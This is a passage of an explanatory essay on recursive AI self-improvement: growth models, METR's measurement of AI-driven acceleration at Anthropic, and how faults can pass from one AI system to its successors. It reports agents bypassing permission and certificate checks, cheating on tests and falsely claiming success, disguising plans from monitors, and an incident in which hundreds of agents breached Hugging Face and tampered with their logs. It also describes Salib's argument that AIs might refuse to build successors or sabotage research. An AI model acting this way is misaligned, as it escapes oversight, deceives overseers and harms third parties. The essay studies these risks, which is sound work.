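Ho and Whitfill's central estimates for three subfields are all above 1, but the 90% intervals are wide, at 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21. Two of the intervals include values below 1, at which progress would slow down.

*r* is hard to estimate partly because nobody has a direct measure of research labour. Ho and Whitfill instead counted the different authors who had published papers in each subfield. If researchers in neighbouring fields also contributed, and their numbers grew at a different rate, the estimate of *r* will be wrong.

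A more serious problem is that computing power grew rapidly during the same period, so some of the progress that the estimates attribute to researchers may have come from bigger computers, or from ideas that only work on bigger computers. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings large gains when developers train with a lot of computing power and much smaller gains otherwise. Any such contribution from computing power would make the historical estimates of *r* too high for a world where software improves quickly while the supply of chips barely changes.

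The average value of λ, 1.40, gives some reason to suspect this. It means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of progress, but Chan and colleagues expect additional researchers to duplicate one another's work. Growth in computing power could explain the extra progress.

Other omissions could make estimates of *r* too low. Most estimates cover pre-training, the stage in which an AI system learns from large amounts of text, but leave out later training and better tools. The model also treats a more capable AI system as equivalent to a larger number of ordinary ones, but an exceptional researcher may be impossible to replace with any number of mediocre ones. If so, gains in capability increase the effective workforce by more than the model assumes.

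In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), Thorstad, the critic of instrumental convergence, argues that accelerating growth of this kind would be very unusual and that its defenders have not provided enough evidence for such a strong claim. Good ideas generally become harder to find. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that in computer hardware, agriculture and drug development, keeping up the same rate of progress has taken more and more researchers.

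The growth model already includes diminishing returns, so they don't settle the disagreement on their own. At a β of about 1, each doubling of software quality makes new ideas so much harder to find that the growth rate would halve if the workforce stayed the same size. The model still produces an explosion because the workforce grows by more than enough to offset this. In agriculture, by contrast, a better crop does not create more plant breeders. Thorstad's argument is stronger as a point about the burden of proof. Three estimates with wide intervals, all from a period when people did the research, are weak evidence for predicting what millions of AI systems would do. Chan and colleagues note that economists have tested such models mainly against growth of a few percent a year.

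### Computing power, data and tasks that resist automation

The 17-month calculation includes only labour as an input. Computing power may be the most important omission, because researchers need it to test their ideas in experiments. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu examined this in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent an intelligence explosion?* (2025). According to Chan and colleagues, the limited data suggest that software alone could not produce an intelligence explosion if experiments need proportionally more computing power as the largest training runs grow. More efficient algorithms alone would not solve this, because they reduce the computing power needed for research and for training by the same proportion.

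It is unclear whether experiments have to grow in this way. A change that improves a small model may do nothing for a large one, in which case researchers must test it at or near full size. But AI companies already predict the performance of large models from much smaller ones, and a larger research workforce might find better ways to do this. This is one of the central questions in the debate, because millions of automated researchers can do useful work with existing chips if small experiments are informative, but otherwise most of them will be waiting for chips to run their experiments.

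Data could also run short. Text on the internet is on course to grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current pace of progress, and people may struggle to write useful examples for systems that are better than they are. Developers have partly avoided this problem in mathematics and coding, where a model can make many attempts and learn from automatic checks of its answers. This method suits AI research fairly well, because an AI agent can change a training program and measure the result. It works less well in biology, where many answers come from slow and expensive experiments. An intelligence explosion might therefore produce systems that are superhuman at AI research well before they are superhuman at medicine.

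AI may be unable to automate some research tasks. If it did nine-tenths of the work instantly and people did the last tenth at their old speed, research would be only ten times as fast. *When does automating AI research produce explosive growth?* (Davidson and colleagues, 2026) models software and hardware together and finds that explosive growth is possible in principle despite such bottlenecks, if automation advances quickly enough. Chan and colleagues call this indirect evidence, since nobody has good data on which tasks will stay difficult or how much they will slow the rest.

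### How long each cycle takes

Even a fully automated laboratory would need time to train its models. The growth model ignores this, and the consequences become strange if we run it for long enough. Each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before, so the total time for infinitely many doublings is finite:

4.5 months / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 19 months

Taken literally, the model implies that software quality becomes infinite two months after progress reaches ten times its starting pace. The tenth doubling would take about 12 days and the twentieth less than a day.

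In *The dynamics of intelligence explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord showed that growth can approach infinity in a finite time only if the time each cycle of self-improvement takes approaches zero. Suppose every cycle takes at least one month and makes the software better by some finite amount. After two years there have been at most 24 cycles, so the software may be enormously better, but not infinitely better. If every cycle takes the same time and multiplies the software's quality by the same factor, growth is exponential, which is fast, but its percentage rate stays constant.

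Training time would limit self-improvement long before its pace approached infinity. Training a leading model can take three months or more, so a doubling could not happen in 12 days if it required a new training run of that length. Developers could shorten the cycle by repeatedly improving one model after its main training, or by finding more efficient ways to train. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how much either method can achieve.

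Ord's result rules out the most extreme mathematical case, in which progress becomes infinite in a finite time. It doesn't rule out a slower acceleration that would still be dangerous, such as one that forced a country to adapt to ten years of AI progress in one year.

### How much AI research have companies automated?

AI companies now use AI in most of their research, though the figures they publish measure different things. Chan and colleagues report the shares of code and of supervised research, while Anthropic stated in *When AI builds itself* that its engineers were shipping on average eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021–2025. OpenAI and Google have both reported that their staff use AI in almost every part of developing new models.

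Writing eight times as much code doesn't mean doing eight times as much research, because engineers also have to choose experiments and interpret the results, and AI may write longer or less useful code than people do. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated that if the additional code were as good and as concise as code from before 2025, coding agents would have more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers under every standard economic model he tried. This was his own view, which others at METR disputed, and only Claude had checked his mathematics.

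According to an entry in METR's *Notes*, a collection of short research updates, maintainers of real software projects would have rejected roughly half of the fixes that AI agents had written and that had passed automatic tests. A company that counts lines of code or passed tests could therefore overestimate how much its research has sped up.

AI can also do some research without help. Chan and colleagues describe systems that found better solutions to an AI safety problem than human experts did. They also describe an automated pipeline that wrote a paper good enough to pass peer review at a machine-learning workshop, where standards can be lower than at the main conference. But AI systems also disobey instructions, cheat on tasks and misreport their work. GPT-6 still failed some of OpenAI's research debugging problems that experienced people could solve in hours or days.

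### What METR found at Anthropic

Counting code or completed tasks shows how much work AI does, but finding out whether AI speeds up progress requires measuring the progress itself. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most thorough attempt so far.

METR's staff worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They examined benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of computing power and algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers, code output and internal surveys. They also interviewed about 15 key employees. Anthropic withheld a small amount of information that it considered too sensitive.

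The main published measure is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many AI benchmarks into one score. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

METR then combined this with other evidence, much of it unpublished. Most of the staff on the project concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reported that some of the team disagreed.

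Benchmark scores could be rising faster for reasons other than AI. METR was confident that the cause was not faster growth in training compute, the computing power Anthropic uses to train its models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's estimate that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, with a lot of uncertainty. This is a share of the increase in pace, not of all progress, so if the pace has doubled and the causes simply add up, Anthropic would still be moving about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI's contribution. METR thought other causes had played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025.

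Anthropic's staff described a much larger effect. In informal Slack polls, users of the company's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that this was double what staff had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence. People answered them with little effort, and a person who finishes one task sooner does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

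METR also looked for obstacles that might stop the acceleration within 12 months. It found no significant limits on algorithms, data, or computing power for training and experiments. This finding is relevant to the frictions in the growth model, but it is weak because METR changed its view of the obstacles several times as it received more information and had little confidence in its final view.

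### How far to trust the result

The index could mislead in either direction. It concentrates on tasks whose answers are easy to check. AI companies can train for these tasks most easily, so progress on messier work may be slower. Anthropic's earlier rate of progress may also have been unusually low, which would make any later rate look impressive. On the other hand, METR saw signs that some growth rates had risen again recently, and the index has sometimes understated the growth of AI's real-world effects.

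Estimates of acceleration also depend on which models they include. The technology writer Ramez Naam argued in September 2026, before METR published its assessment, that the predicted acceleration was missing. METR had evidence that outside critics did not, including results from three unreleased models that finished training between July and October. The system card for Haiku 5.5, a model that Anthropic had released, gave an acceleration of 1.7 times. METR's figure was higher because it included newer internal models. Sceptics were right to ask for evidence of acceleration, but released models can lag behind those a company uses for its own research.

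Few outsiders can check METR's reasoning, because Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR says the public therefore has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal. METR takes no payment for its assessments, though AI companies give it free access to their models. Anthropic supplied the data while it was preparing to go public, when its rate of progress would clearly interest investors.

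Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the missing details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would make the risks worse. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and said Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks. His argument is plausible, but it also means that stronger evidence of AI speeding up research gives a company more reason to keep that evidence from the public.

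*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI had made research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two, which it thought more likely to be too high than too low, but it also called an overall figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version. The two versions don't contradict each other, but a reader of the public one would have been more confident than Anthropic was that the speedup was below two.

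The factor of two matters because Anthropic's safety policy uses it as a threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that the threshold is met if Anthropic sees or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. Anthropic told prospective investors in early November that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thinks they may already have crossed its early warning threshold for automated research. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version.

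### What a doubling implies

Cotra argues that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than that. A model's capability depends on its algorithms and on the computing power used to train it, so if computing power has kept growing at the same rate, better algorithms must account for the whole acceleration. If algorithms used to supply between half and two-thirds of the growth in capability, they would have to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the overall rate. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for doubt about how much AI contributed.

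Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiments. Cotra assumes that the two are equally important, so the pace of discovery rises with the square root of each. Making discovery 2 to 3 times faster with the same experiments would then take 4 to 9 times as much labour. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so AI has to contribute more and more just to maintain the new pace. Her very uncertain estimate is about 10 times. This is close to the 12 that staff reported, but the polls are too weak to confirm it.

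Cotra asks readers to imagine researchers who have ten days to work for every day that passes outside. She warns that the speed-up could compound, and that a naive extrapolation would put superintelligence less than a year away.

Cotra's numbers can also support a more cautious view. In her model, ten times the labour makes the discovery of algorithms about three times as fast. In the model that Chan and colleagues use, with λ at 1.40, it would make discovery 25 times as fast. The gain is smaller in Cotra's model because researchers share a limited supply of computing power for experiments. Her figure implies a λ of about a half, so *r* would be above 1 only if β were below about a half. Ideas would then have to get harder to find much more slowly than Ho and Whitfill's average suggests. The estimates come from different models, so we can't simply combine them to calculate *r*. But they show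 that a large increase in research labour does not guarantee an explosion, and that the outcome depends heavily on how much researchers can learn from each experiment.

Anthropic also kept adding computing power during its acceleration. METR ruled out *faster* growth in training compute as the cause, but that does not show that progress would continue without any growth. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Tom Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) defines self-sustaining acceleration as the point at which AI systems can keep accelerating progress with no increase in outside inputs, such as people and computing power. Chan and colleagues, who rely on that paper's analysis, judged in September that AI had not reached this point but that newer systems were probably approaching it.

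### How close is full automation?

For now, "self-improvement" mostly means people using AI to improve AI. Anthropic's staff told METR that their research had sped up mainly through AI assistance rather than fully autonomous AI work. McCandlish summarised METR as concluding that AI cannot yet independently make the most important contributions to training a model. Anthropic wrote in *When AI builds itself* that it had not achieved full recursive self-improvement and that doing so was not inevitable.

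The measured doubling is limited evidence about the growth model, because the model describes a laboratory in which AI has already replaced human labour. *r* determines what happens from then on. At Anthropic, people still choose much of the research and can slow it down. Their involvement could keep the acceleration modest for years, or it could be the last major bottleneck, in which case progress would be much faster once it was removed.

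Forecasts of when that might happen vary widely. METR measures the length of tasks that AI can complete by how long they take humans. That length used to double about every seven months, but since 2024 it has doubled about every three months. Chan and colleagues extrapolate that, if the recent trend continues, AI could by mid-2028 complete research projects that take an expert several months. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In February 2026, Kwa published a simple model and used it to predict that AI would not automate 99% of AI research until around 2032. He made that forecast before METR assessed Anthropic and saw some signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger part.

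## Can faults build up as AI systems develop their successors?

Faults can build up from one AI system to the next even if no system aims at harm. A flaw in one version can get into the data, code or tests that shape its successor, and later versions build on it. Researchers have produced this effect in experiments with self-improving agents. The published evidence doesn't show it happening across generations of leading models, where people still do part of the work and can look for faults. The risk grows as people hand that work to AI.

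### How a fault gets passed on

*Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) compares two coding agents that each find a way around a permission check. One produces an unsafe result but keeps no record of it, so it can't pass the mistake on. The other saves the workaround as a reusable skill, gets a high score for its task and uses the skill again. A model trained on this second agent's work may learn the same shortcut.

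The paper explains the difference in terms borrowed from evolution. The improvement process produces several possible changes (variation), a test decides which one to keep (selection), and later versions carry its effects (inheritance). In simplified form, an updater *U* proposes a set of changes *D* to the system *S*, an evaluator *J* selects one of them, and *F* applies it:

Dₜ = the changes that Uₜ proposes for Sₜ

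Δₜ = the change that Jₜ selects from Dₜ

Sₜ₊₁ = F(Sₜ, Δₜ)

The selected change only has to pass *J*, so it isn't guaranteed to make the system safer or even to improve it. In a recursive process, *U* and *J* can change too.

Pu and colleagues divide each cycle into four stages, in which the system diagnoses its limitations, generates possible changes, evaluates them and implements the ones it accepts. The system can then improve its own improvement procedure in the same way. Their survey describes an experiment by Roesner and Kohno (2026) in which a fault passed through all four stages. The experiment used Hyperagents, a system in which one agent can rewrite a second agent that does the tasks, and can also rewrite its own method of improving that agent. Some of the tasks used self-signed certificates, which normally fail the check that a website is what it claims to be. The improving agent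 responded by adding a permanent instruction to skip the check.

Successors inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for ordinary tasks that were new to them, even after further rounds of improvement on a clean benchmark. This shows that a fault can persist after its source is removed. One likely reason is that a clean benchmark stops rewarding a shortcut without penalising it. Roesner and Kohno poisoned the original benchmark deliberately, so their result doesn't measure how often this would happen by accident.

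Language models could go through a similar cycle with even less human involvement. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that people only have to start. The model then collects or generates its own training data, selects the best examples, trains on them and refines its answers, while automated evaluation guides each round. Developers have a good reason to build such systems, because data from human experts is expensive. Parts of the cycle already exist. For example, the filter that chose pages for FineWeb-Edu, a collection of web text, was trained on a language model's ratings. But if one model writes an example, selects it and grades the result, a mistake that the model can't recognise may get past all three steps.

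### What happens over a hundred updates

Suppose each update has a 99% chance of preserving a safety property, such as reliably refusing to help with a cyberattack. If the updates are independent and nobody restores the property once it is lost, the chance that it survives *n* updates is 0.99ⁿ. That is about 90% after 10 updates, 50% after 69 and 37% after 100. The 99% figure is only illustrative, but the calculation shows how a risk that looks acceptable at each update can make losing the property likely over many updates.

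Checks can change the result a great deal. Let *q* be the chance that an update damages the property, and *m* the share of damage that the checks miss. If developers undo all the damage they find, the chance of surviving 100 updates is

(1 − q × m)¹⁰⁰

The table uses a *q* of 1% and checks that each catch 90% of the damage.

| Checks on each update | Chance that the property survives 100 updates |
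|---|---|
| None | 37% |
| One check | 90% |
| Two checks with identical blind spots | 90% |
| Two checks, where the second is blind to half of what the first misses | 95% |
| Two independent checks | 99% |

A second check with the same blind spots as the first misses the same faults. This is a problem for any plan to have copies of a model check one another's work.

Developers might also repair damage they missed at first. If each update has a 10% chance of restoring a lost property, the probability that the property is intact settles at about 91% instead of falling towards zero. Pu and colleagues cite another survey that found only limited evidence of repair across successor systems.

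The updates may not be independent either. Suppose 99% of improvement procedures never damage the property, and the other 1% destroy it at the first update. The first update is as risky as before, but the property now has a 99% chance of surviving all 100. However, every system built with a bad procedure fails in the same way, so comparing those systems would reveal nothing unusual.

All of this treats damage as random, but selection can make damage much more likely. Suppose a developer tests ten candidates at each update and picks the one with the highest score. Each has a 1% chance of having lost the property, and losing it raises the score because the system no longer stops to ask permission. The developer therefore picks a damaged candidate whenever there is one. The chance of keeping the property falls from 99% to about 90% per update, and from 37% to less than 0.01% over 100 updates.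 A test that penalised the loss would reverse the effect, because the developer would then pick a damaged candidate only if all ten were damaged.

### When the test changes too

A self-improving system may also change the test that selects its updates, which Gong and colleagues call evaluator drift. Suppose a model grades answers to decide which ones will train its successor, and the successor then becomes the grader. If the first model overrates confident answers, its successor will learn from an unusually confident set and may overrate them even more. Pu and colleagues cite research by Song and colleagues (2026) showing that the scores used to accept changes can rise while correctness on outside measures falls.

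Even a fixed test is a poor guide if systems learn to game it. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) cites results from Anthropic's and OpenAI's reports on their own models. On coding tasks that were impossible to complete, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29% of samples. Impossible tasks are an extreme case because honest work cannot pass, but these results are a fair warning about selecting successors by test scores alone.

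The Darwin Gödel Machine selects its successors largely by test scores. It is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical AI that rewrites its own code only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, used coding benchmarks instead. They began with one simple coding agent. In each of 80 rounds, an agent examined its own test results, proposed a new feature and rewrote its code to add it. Performance on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, rose from 20% to 50%. Only the agent's tools and working methods changed, not the underlying language model.

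The system was more likely to choose high-scoring agents as parents, and it discarded agents that no longer ran or could no longer edit code. These rules would not remove an agent that wrote good code but had lost a safeguard. For safety, Zhang and colleagues relied on isolation, human oversight and a record of every change. They also prevented the agents from changing the rules for choosing parents. The system keeps an archive of earlier agents, so people could also go back to a version from before a fault appeared.

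### How much safety do self-improving agents lose?

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, measured the safety of agents before and after they improved themselves. One was a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B, a large open model. Over three rounds of software problems, it summarised the strategies it had used and stored them as a memory. The researchers then asked it for harmful code. With the memory, the agent refused 54.4% of the requests, down from 99.4% without it, and complied successfully with 20.6%, up from 0.6%.

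The model had not changed, so a safety test of the model alone would have missed the problem. The comparison doesn't show whether the strategies themselves weakened the refusals or whether any long text about completing software tasks would have had a similar effect. Either way, an agent that carries such notes into its next task is less safe than the one developers tested.

Shao and colleagues also gave seven leading models of the time written histories of past actions and the feedback on those actions. The 40 cases covered sales, customer service, medicine and finance. In more than 60% of them, models including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro repeated what had earned good feedback even though it now harmed the user or the business. In one case, a medical assistant reassured a person who had been shot and suggested deep breathing. The researchers wrote the histories by hand, which makes the cases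 easier to compare but less like experience that an agent gathers for itself. They report similar results from simulating the conversations in full.

Retraining had a similar effect. In a method called Absolute Zero, a model sets itself coding problems and learns by solving them. Every model that Shao and colleagues tested was less safe after training on data it had generated itself. They ran Absolute Zero for 200 steps, testing safety every ten, and safety declined gradually. A separate agent that operated a computer lost its ability to refuse harmful instructions and stopped avoiding phishing websites. These models are now old, so the exact rates may not apply to current systems, but the experiments show that practice at useful tasks can weaken safety without an attacker or a harmful goal.

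Traits can also pass between models through data that seems unrelated to those traits. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes an experiment by Cloud and colleagues (2025), who prompted a "teacher" model to be obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then trained a "student" model on the numbers, and the student sometimes acquired the obsession. Cloud and colleagues found the effect in GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 models and a small Qwen model, and other researchers found it in one of Google's Gemma models. If harmful traits can spread this way, developers can't stop them just by removing harmful content from the training data.

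The later paper attributes the effect to LoRA, a training method that saves computing resources by adjusting a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model. If that is right, successors should be less vulnerable when developers train all their parameters. The explanation is hard to check for the models in which the effect was most reliable, because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

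### Would people still notice?

Chan and colleagues warn that as people do less AI research, they could lose the opportunity and the expertise to find and fix problems. They will probably lose the opportunity first. Someone who writes the training code and watches the experiment may notice an odd result that never reaches the final summary. Bowkis and colleagues expect human researchers eventually to work like a funding body, setting priorities and judging finished work. AI can also produce research faster than people can read it, so reviewers may feel pressure to approve it quickly.

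Expertise would probably disappear more slowly. Researchers learn to recognise a bad experiment partly by running bad experiments. If AI does most of the routine work, today's experts will keep their skills for a while, but fewer newcomers will acquire them. The loss might go unnoticed until something went wrong, because the people reviewing AI's work would not know what they had missed.

To test for this, Bowkis and colleagues suggest having one team use an AI agent to hide errors in a set of research papers while another team tries to find them with AI assistance. If developers repeated the exercise every year, they could find out whether their reviewers were getting worse at catching errors. The exercise would cover only the kinds of error that the first team thought to plant.

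### Can AI do the safety research instead?

AI might make up for the loss of human attention by doing alignment research, the work of making AI systems act as their developers and users intend. Under one common plan, Agent 0 helps show that Agent 1 is safe, Agent 1 does the same for Agent 2, and people delegate more at each step. Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue that this plan could produce convincing but badly mistaken safety assessments even if no agent tries to sabotage the research.

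The argument that faults can build up depends on how hard the work is to check. Experts can usually agree on whether a proof is valid or a program works. It is much harder to judge whether a model that behaved honestly in tests will stay honest when it is more capable and has real power. Human judgement about such questions is often wrong. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light was carried by a substance called the luminiferous aether, an idea that physicists abandoned after experiments and Einstein's theory. They had time to correct this mistake, but if a company wrongly concludes that an AI system is safe and deploys it, the system may cause harm before anyone corrects the error.

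People make these errors too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect AI's errors to be harder to find. Training an AI to win human approval removes only the mistakes that reviewers notice. AI also makes mistakes that people would not think to look for. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested. More advanced systems might rely on arguments that people cannot follow.

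Even correct research can add up to a wrong conclusion. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that the next agent is not scheming (pursuing a hidden objective). Suppose the odds start even and each paper doubles the odds that the agent is not scheming. If the papers are independent, the probability of scheming falls to about 0.1%. But suppose all ten rely on one theory of how models behave, and there is a 10% chance that the theory is wrong and the papers are worthless. The probability of scheming is then about 5%.

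This is a strong argument for caution, though nobody has measured how often reviewers miss AI's errors compared with those of human researchers. An experiment by researchers at Anthropic and the University of California, Berkeley, gives more hope about problems that are easier to measure. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), teams of five agents, all running Claude Opus 4.8, tried to correct failures in small open models. The ten failures included deception, power seeking and sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong). Each agent proposed a training method, applied it for about 30 minutes on a single chip and received scores on three to five safety tests. It could repeat this for up to 48 hours.

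The agents never saw the test questions, and a method scored zero overall unless it improved on every test. The researchers also kept a further test secret, and for all ten failures the top-scoring method beat the original model on it. The methods chosen for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. When the agents optimised for a single test, the improvement did not generalise. This supports the conclusion from the arithmetic that several different checks are much more useful than one.

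For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety had up to eight hours each to propose a method. Their ideas covered seven of the failures, and the agents' best method did better on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favored the agents, because the people could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' best score came from about 150 attempts. But the agents cost about $4 an hour and the people $150, and starting from a human idea did not improve the agents' performance. A company that saw such results would have little reason to keep people doing the research, and the loss of expertise could begin this way.

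Chen and colleagues also had a weaker model work on a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet 5 had to address all ten failures together, because fixing one can make another worse. The resulting model scored 65% for alignment in simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released.

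The agents sometimes cheated. Monitoring flagged 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted the same model in the hope of a luckier score. In others, agents imitated the format of the tests or tried to disguise a banned plan from the reviewer. None of the methods reported in the paper came from a cheating attempt. However, Claude Opus 4.8 both ran the agents and confirmed the cases of cheating, so the checker may have shared the agents' blind spots. Chen and colleagues add that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

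The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Chen and colleagues chose failures that already have tests, partly because of the problem Bowkis and colleagues describe, and they accept that their results may not extend to research that is hard to supervise. They also expect safety to improve more slowly than capability if serious failures appear only during tasks that last for days. Automated research could therefore be good at stopping known faults from building up. But agents can't work on faults that nobody has thought to test for, and such faults are also the most likely to pass unnoticed to a successor.

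### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI had about 1,200 internal AI agents working on cybersecurity tests, which they were supposed to do separately. According to Chan and colleagues, the agents instead coordinated through an improvised message board, gained unauthorised access to the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to obtain private information. They also tried to tamper with the records of their actions. Ryan Greenblatt, Ajeya Cotra and Hjalmar Wijk, who investigated the incident for METR and Redwood Research, found that about 700 agents had joined the attack. Its main purpose seemed to be finding out how the tests were scored.

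The incident is direct evidence that agents can go to great lengths over a test score, which should worry a company that selects successors by such scores. It also gives reason to doubt two safeguards against inherited faults. Developers need accurate records to trace where a fault came from, and these agents tried to alter their own records. Having many agents check one another is also less reassuring when hundreds can join in the same misconduct.

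But the incident doesn't show faults building up over generations, because the agents' task was to complete tests, not to build a successor. Chan and colleagues use it to illustrate the danger of AI systems escaping containment. They treat the possibility that a misaligned system could "poison" the development of its successors as a separate risk. Gong and colleagues point out that similar failures in several systems may have a common cause, so showing that a fault was inherited requires tracing how it was passed on and testing the descendants independently. That would mean finding out whether an earlier model had the same tendency and whether training passed it on.

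### Would AI systems fear their own successors?

AI systems might refuse to build successors if they can't be sure what those successors will be like. Salib (2024) argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* that people's reasons to fear more capable AI apply equally to an AI deciding whether to improve itself.

In one thought experiment, an AI is rewarded for producing paperclips but learns to value bending metal. It trains a more capable successor with the same reward. The successor discovers that casting paperclips is more efficient and comes to value casting. The makers would consider this progress, but it is a disaster for the original AI because the successor will use the metal for something other than bending. The original can reuse the reward it was trained on, but it can't simply copy its learned values, which are spread across billions of parameters that nobody knows how to read.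 Even exact copies might not help, because they would compete with each other if each wanted to bend the metal itself.

Whether an AI holds back depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: understanding this danger, improving AI, and aligning a successor with its own goals. Salib considers all six possible orders and expects understanding to come first and alignment last. When he was writing, GPT-4 could already explain the danger, but nobody had solved alignment. An AI would therefore understand the danger before it could remove it, and would hold back. He adds that AI systems might agree on a pause more easily than people, for instance by showing one another their code. He predicts that progress will level off at roughly human ability, "at least if AIs have their way".

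So far there is no sign of such a plateau. METR found progress at Anthropic speeding up, and Chen and colleagues don't report any resistance from Claude Sonnet 5 when it helped to train a stronger model. This doesn't refute Salib, because his prediction is about AI systems that have a choice, and people gave the orders in both cases.

The argument also assumes that the AI has stable goals and wants to protect them. This is less certain given evidence that models often fail incoherently, and given some philosophers' claim that rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. Salib concedes in a footnote that people could improve AI using narrow systems that have no awareness of their own situation, and he calls this a serious danger. The faults in the experiments don't require such awareness either, since an agent can add an instruction to skip a security check without considering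 what its successors will value.

Salib suggests that AI systems might go beyond refusing and obstruct human researchers by corrupting data, adding bugs to code and producing misleading results. He presents this as a way AI might save people from building superintelligence, but the AI systems would also be deliberately putting faults into the next generation. An AI that learned how to align its successors would no longer have a reason to wait, and it could then pass on its own goals accurately, including any that its makers never intended.

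## Could technology advance faster than society can defend itself?

Self-improving AI could cause large harm even if no system passed on a fault to its successor. If AI speeds up research in general, it will speed up research into weapons as well as medicines, and people may not finish protecting themselves against one new danger before the next appears. How serious this is depends largely on how much defensive work AI can also speed up.

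### A century of progress in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse give the fullest version of the argument in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from the research organisation Forethought. They think that once AI can do most research, the world will probably see a century's worth of technological progress within a decade, unless countries agree to slow down. To illustrate this pace, they imagine that everything people discovered and invented between 1925 and 2025 had arrived by 1935. Physicists would have gone from discovering nuclear fission to testing an atomic bomb in about 200 days. The Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum.

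The danger comes from technology speeding up while people's thinking does not. If both sped up by the same factor, history would take the same course, only faster. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare the mismatch to an ordinary century of invention in which everybody is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

Their estimate starts from the growth of human research effort, which is about 4% a year. When they wrote, the cost of running an AI model of a given ability was falling about tenfold a year, and the computing power available to run models was growing about 2.5-fold. Multiplying the two gives research effort by AI that grows 25-fold a year, or about 600 times as fast as human effort. This makes little difference while AI does a small share of research. Once AI contributes as much as people do, which they think fairly likely within a decade or two, total effort grows at nearly the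 AI rate.

MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for diminishing returns with a growth model like the one Chan and colleagues use. They find that achieving a century of progress in a decade would require research effort to increase 600-fold, nearly doubling every year. Human research effort growing at 4% a year increases about 50-fold in a century. Compressing the progress into a decade requires a larger increase because the extra researchers have less time to work.

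*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives a conservative scenario in which AI research effort grows fivefold a year after it matches human effort. This amounts to about ten million-fold growth over a decade, enough for more than 300 years of progress in the paper's model. (A later passage says ten billion-fold, which doesn't match the paper's table.) To allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment, the paper raises the required growth to 10,000-fold, which the conservative scenario still exceeds by a wide margin. The scenario doesn't need *r* above 1, because it assumes that AI does not speed up its own improvement. But it does assume that, over ten years, computing power for running AI grows 1,000-fold and efficiency improves 10,000-fold.

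The weakest step is the allowance for physical limits, which MacAskill and Moorhouse assume rather than estimate. Some delays don't shrink however many researchers there are, such as when a study has to follow patients for five years. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that progress is an average across fields, so mathematics, computer science and simulation could supply a century's worth even if medicine didn't advance. That may save the estimate, but it makes the outlook for defence worse, because a century of progress in software would create new ways to cause harm while medicine gained almost no new ways to treat it.

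### Which dangers would follow?

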